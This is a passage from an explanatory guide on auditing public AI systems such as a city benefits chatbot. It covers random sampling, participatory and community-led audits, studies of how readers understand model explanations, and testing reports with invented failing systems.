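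| Share of failures that reach the charity | Failures in the year | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 250 | 3,000 | 5% |

The charity has the same 12 answers in every row. It can't work out what share of such answers reached it, because people who never learned that they could appeal have no reason to complain. Collecting 50 more examples wouldn't help, since the increase might only mean that more people had heard of the charity.

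Random sampling removes this unknown. The city numbers all 60,000 answers and a computer picks 400, with every answer equally likely to be picked. Volunteers read them and find that 20 leave out the right to appeal. The estimated failure rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%, which corresponds to about 2,000 to 4,600 answers a year. If each answer takes a minute to read and two people read every one, ten volunteers can finish in 80 minutes.

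The 12 examples still disprove any claim that the chatbot always mentions appeals, and the volunteers used them to decide what to count. Deliberate searching is also much better than random sampling at finding rare dangers. If one answer in 10,000 told someone to stop taking their medicine, a random sample of 400 would miss the problem 96% of the time. A sensible audit uses people's worst experiences to decide what to look for, then takes a random sample to find out how common it is.

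Sampling what people actually received can also reveal harms that arise from the way they use a personalised system. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss these harms. For example, a tester with a new account may never see what the chatbot tells someone after three weeks of conversation. The volunteers should therefore read some whole conversations, after the city has removed names and other private details.

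If the city refuses to share its records, the charity could ask 40 claimants to save the next ten answers they get, good or bad, so that they don't choose only the shocking ones. The result would describe only those 40 people, and it would be less certain than if the 400 answers came from 400 different people, because one person's questions tend to be similar.

### Who does the work

Asking volunteers to do work similar to what companies pay professional testers for can look like a way to save money. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum argue more broadly that many user-audit schemes leave individuals to investigate a system and build a case about it without the technical knowledge they need. People with poor internet access may be unable to take part.

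Better software only partly enables people to test a system themselves. In a test of *VERA* (2026), a dashboard for evaluating language models, only five of nine participants managed to start an evaluation at the first attempt, and two gave up within seconds. Yet participants rated the ease of starting an evaluation on their own at 4.1 out of 5, so an organiser who asked only for their opinions would have missed the difficulty.

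The Eticas Foundation, where Galdon-Clavell and colleagues work, pairs technical auditors with community organisations. The auditors handle the statistics, while the organisations help choose the system, explain how it affects people, and recruit participants who trust them. Eticas used this approach to audit Azul, an insurer's tool in Spain that prices life insurance by estimating a customer's age, weight and smoking habits from a face scan. Cedown Jerez, a local Down's syndrome organisation, found people willing to contribute their data, and they didn't need to know how face analysis works to take part.

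Paying people is the simplest remedy and needn't cost much. Forty people working two hours each at €20 an hour would cost €1,600, while Amsterdam spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check. The organiser also has to budget for facilitators, childcare and interpreters. Recruitment takes time as well, as Munarini (2025) describes in *When no one shows up (at first)*, an account of running workshops on equity in AI.

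### Who is missing

The people who come forward to test a system may differ from those it harms most. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes an audit by 16 queer participants at an AI conference, all with technical expertise. They could draw on their own experience of prejudice, but a queer teenager without that expertise might use a chatbot differently and run into other problems.

Companies often don't involve affected people who aren't users. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed AI practitioners and found that 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any of them. A benefits claimant is typically affected without being a user, because an official uses the system. Some affected people don't know there is a system to test. When Eticas studied RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend,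 it found that the people most directly affected were the least aware that the system existed.

An agency that holds a list of claimants can invite a random selection to take part and pay those who accept. Some will still refuse, so the report should compare those who took part with everyone on the list. Where no list exists, community organisations may be the only way to reach people. For an audit of ride-hailing prices, Eticas needed the locations of Roma settlements in Spain, which were missing from official records, and got them from a long-established Roma organisation.

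### When the developer doesn't listen

None of this obliges a developer to change anything. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop the Smart Check experiment, but the city went ahead. In the 2025 survey of practitioners, the most common ways of involving outsiders were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which probably take place after a company has decided what the system is for.

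A company may benefit from an audit even if it ignores the findings. Di Campli San Vito told the University of Glasgow that participatory auditing offers "a potential new selling point for AI", since a developer could advertise that a diverse range of people had checked its product. That could reward companies for running participatory audits well, but it could also reward what O'Hara and colleagues call "participation-washing", in which people take part but have no real influence. A certificate should therefore depend on how the company dealt with the findings, not only on whether it held workshops.

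Lam points out that a third party can host an audit without the company's consent if it can obtain suitable data, though it then has to rely on public pressure. People in the EU can also request their own data under the GDPR and pass it to an auditor. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise community groups to decide before the audit how they will use the results, for example in a lawsuit or a campaign, because a court may need different evidence than a newspaper would.

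When the organisation does cooperate, the participants can ask for its commitments in writing before they start. For the benefits chatbot, the city could agree to answer every finding within 60 days, say what it will change or why it won't, and let the charity publish the report either way. It could also agree that if more than 2% of a random sample of answers leave out the right to appeal, it will switch the chatbot off for those questions until a new sample shows the fault is fixed.

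## Testing whether readers can now judge the system

A city can publish plain error rates, a careful letter and an auditor's findings and still not know whether anyone can use them. The obvious way to find out is to ask readers whether the report was clear, and whether they feel informed and trust the system.

Asking readers whether a report is clear and whether they trust the system doesn't show whether they have judged the system correctly. A report can seem clear because its writer left out the difficult parts, and an average trust score of 4 out of 5 is a good result only if the system deserves that much trust.

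In an online experiment with 280 people, researchers compared three ways of explaining a model's prediction about someone's risk of obesity or of reoffending. The first listed how much each fact counted, the second gave a rule, such as "family history of obesity, aged 23 to 26, no exercise", and the third was a counterfactual. Each came as a chart or as text, and a control group saw only the prediction. Participants then ticked the facts they thought the model had used.

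The type of explanation affected what people understood. In the obesity task, the explanation had named about 90% of the facts that a typical reader of rules ticked. For counterfactuals the figure was about 30%, no better than in the control group, partly because a counterfactual names only the facts that would have to change, while the model also uses others. The choice of chart or text mainly affected people's confidence. Charts made readers more confident in their own predictions, but only in the obesity task, and each combination had just 20 readers. How well people said they understood the model did not correlate with how well they did.

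Trust can fall as understanding improves. In an experiment on charts that explain a model, people trusted the model less when shown designs they understood better, largely because they noticed more bias.

It is better to give readers a task. They can look up a fact in the report, such as how many of every 100 people flagged had done nothing wrong, or predict what the system will do with a new case. Shen and colleagues included both kinds of question in their quiz about COMPAS. These tasks help explain why readers go wrong, but readers can do well on both and still miss a serious fault. Because the main purpose of the report is to let readers tell a sound system from a failing one, the test must also have them do exactly that.

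### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices, nearly all with a model's help. In the first, 1,250 people in five groups saw the same New York apartments. Four groups also saw the same predictions from a model, and only the description of the model varied. Two of these groups read that it used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other two read that it used eight. In each pair, one group could see how much each fact added to the price, and the other saw only the result. The fifth group had no model.

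Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. For each of 12 more, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. The version of the paper published in 2021 gives the average results for the first ten of these, which were ordinary apartments:

| Model that people saw | Error in predicting the model | Gap between own price and the model's | Error in own price |
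|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were easily the best at predicting its output. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. But they didn't follow it any more closely, and their own price estimates were no more accurate. People without a model did worse, with an average error of $331,000, but those with one would have done better still by copying its predictions.

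The last apartment was chosen to test whether people would catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model's estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to that estimate than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screen.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those shown its workings were no longer at a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. Alternatively, people who had correctly guessed the model's inflated price may have stuck too close to their guess.

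The fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore dropped the guessing step. People who could see the workings did worse again, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and among them the researchers found no significant difference between those who could see the workings and those who couldn't.

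These results aren't a good reason to hide a model's workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the test case by looking at the model's weights and seeing how much it would overprice bathrooms. They knew what to look for, but most of their participants, who had the same numbers, didn't. The experiments also covered only one simple kind of model and one subject, so publishing a welfare model's formula might have a different effect. Still, a publisher can't assume that readers who can predict a system's output will notice when it is wrong.

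### Conclusions the explanation doesn't support

Readers can also infer too much from an accurate explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for simple models that predict the risk of disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only the first. For example, one bar chart showed how important each health measure was to the model overall. Readers could tell from it whether glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each measure's effect.

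People judged the first statement correctly 85% of the time with a map of how two measures affected the result, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with a display of the whole model. The second statement was much harder. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, and the paper's regression coefficients imply roughly 20% to 27% for the other three. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would score 33%.

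Participants who misread the bar chart or the whole model were also more confident than those who recognised its limits, so a confident reader has not necessarily understood.

Xuan and colleagues' study suggests that people read too much into all four explanations, including the ones they called easy. The study also concludes that the explanations people find easiest are the most misleading, but the evidence for this is weaker. People found the display of the whole model hard, yet they missed its limits about as often as those of the two easy charts. Only counterfactuals clearly differed from the rest. The statements people were asked to judge also varied between explanations, and some may have been harder to judge than others.

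Ana could make the same mistake with the letter about her housing benefit. It says that the tool would not have picked her claim if the department had her tenancy agreement, or if she had moved twice instead of three times. She could easily conclude that these were the two main reasons for her score, although her rent added eight points and the missing agreement only four. A quiz about the letter should therefore include a question whose right answer is "I can't tell from this letter".

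### A test with a planted failure

The odd apartment was a useful test because the researchers knew the model's price was wrong. A publisher can test a report similarly, by inventing a system that fails and seeing whether readers notice. Yoo ran a comparable check on the drafter of an audit report by shuffling the evidence.

The first step is to recruit test readers from the real audience, which for a benefits tool means claimants rather than the developer's colleagues. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with more education understood the explanations better, so testing the report on graduates would probably make it look clearer than it is.

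The publisher then writes two reports, one about a system that meets its published claims and one about a system that misses one of them. In the earlier example, the city promised that its tool would delay no more than 40 correct claims in every 1,000. The first report could give a figure of 35 and the second 55. Everything else should stay the same, including the tone, because a gloomier report would give the answer away. Someone who knows the evidence well should confirm that 55 counts as a failure.

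A computer assigns each reader one of the reports at random. No reader should see both, since comparing them would make the difference obvious. Testers also shouldn't tell readers to look for a fault. The message about the odd apartment changed how people priced it, so a hint that real readers won't get would spoil the test. Any quiz questions should come after the verdict, since they could also give hints.

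Finally, the publisher asks readers for a verdict and a reason. "Does this tool do what the city promised?" is a better question than "Do you support this tool?", because someone can reasonably oppose a tool that meets all its targets. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check before the pilot had produced any results. The reason helps the publisher distinguish understanding from general suspicion. A reader who objects because 55 is more than 40 has understood the report. Someone whose reason is that "computers always get it wrong" would probably also have objected to the system that was sound.

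Afterwards, the city should tell everyone who took part that the results were invented.

### Fifty readers per report

Suppose the city is choosing between two ways of writing its report. Version A describes the tool's mistakes in detail, and version B puts each result next to the limit the city promised. The city writes both versions for the sound system and for the failing one, which makes four reports, and gives each to 50 claimants.

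| | Object to the failing system | Object to the sound system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 points |
| Version B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 points |

Readers of version A give the right verdict 60 times out of 100 (45 objections to the failing system and 15 approvals of the sound one), compared with 80 out of 100 for readers of version B. Version A's readers catch more failures, so a campaigner might prefer that version, but most of them object whatever the results are.

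Version B is better even for someone who cares mainly about catching failures. If every reader of version B who approved of the system tossed a coin and objected on heads, five more people on average would object to the failing system, making 45, the same as with version A. Another 20 would object to the sound system, making 30, still fewer than version A's 35. Version A's extra catches therefore come from suspicion that readers could have had without reading anything.

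The difference also matters to whoever receives the objections. If one system in ten is failing, about one in eight objections from readers of version A will be about a failing system, compared with nearly one in three from readers of version B.

With only 50 readers per report, some of the difference could be chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who object to the two systems and *n* is the number of readers per report, the rough 95% margin of error on the difference is:

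margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

For version A, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 15 percentage points, and for version B it is about 16. Version A's true difference could plausibly be from 5 to 35 points, and version B's from 44 to 76. The 40-point gap between the versions has a margin of about 22 points, so version B's advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

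Halving these margins would take four times as many readers. With only 12 readers per report, version B's margin would be about 32 points. The city could still see that version B worked, but it couldn't tell a version like A from one that gave readers no information.

A good result also applies only to the kind of failure the city planted. Readers who notice that 55 is above a limit of 40 may not notice that the report has no results for parents, or that the test claims all came from one office. The city should repeat the test with the other failures that would harm claimants most.

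### When a report fails the test

The readers' reasons are the best guide to what to change. If they misread the numbers or missed the important one, the city should try another format. Based on the experiment with the odd apartment, the city could point out an unusual result directly, for example by writing "This is above the limit we promised." It might also help to ask readers what result they would accept before showing them the actual one, since people who priced the apartments first were less easily misled. The city would need to test this separately.

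For letters about individual decisions, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) found that people understood better and were more satisfied when given several counterfactuals instead of one. In another experiment, people understood a range of values better than a single value, so Ana would learn more from "more than six months in your job" than from "seven months in your job".

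A second explanation can also correct a misreading of the first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a method for choosing pairs of explanations that fit together without repeating each other. In Ana's letter, one more sentence might be enough: "Your three moves and your rent raised your score most." Xuan and colleagues recommend pairs like this because nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out. The test shows which mistakes readers actually make. The city should try the new version on new readers, since the first group already knows what to look for.

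Some statements about a system are too broad for readers to judge in any format. Claimants can't judge "the tool is fair" from a page of results, but they can judge "the tool delays no more than 50 correct claims in every 1,000 from parents". The narrower statement is easier to check but tells them less, so the city has to say what it is no longer asserting. Otherwise readers may mistake the narrow statement for the broad one.

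Training makes sense for people who will read many reports, such as a regulator's staff or a standing panel of claimants, but not for someone who gets a single letter. It should include reports about systems that failed. The people who priced apartments practised on ten and were shown the real prices, but all ten were ordinary, and the practice did not prepare them well for an unusual one. The test after the training should use a kind of failure that the readers haven't practised on, to check that they can apply what they learned to new failures.

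If none of this works, an expert has to make the judgment, and the city should admit it:

> We tested this summary on 200 claimants, and they could not reliably tell from it whether the tool was working. Ines Keller, an outside auditor, has checked the full results and thinks the tool is working. We paid her, but we could not change her report. You can read the report or ask her a question at the address below.

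The city should test this paragraph as well, by asking readers who decided that the tool works and who paid for that opinion.
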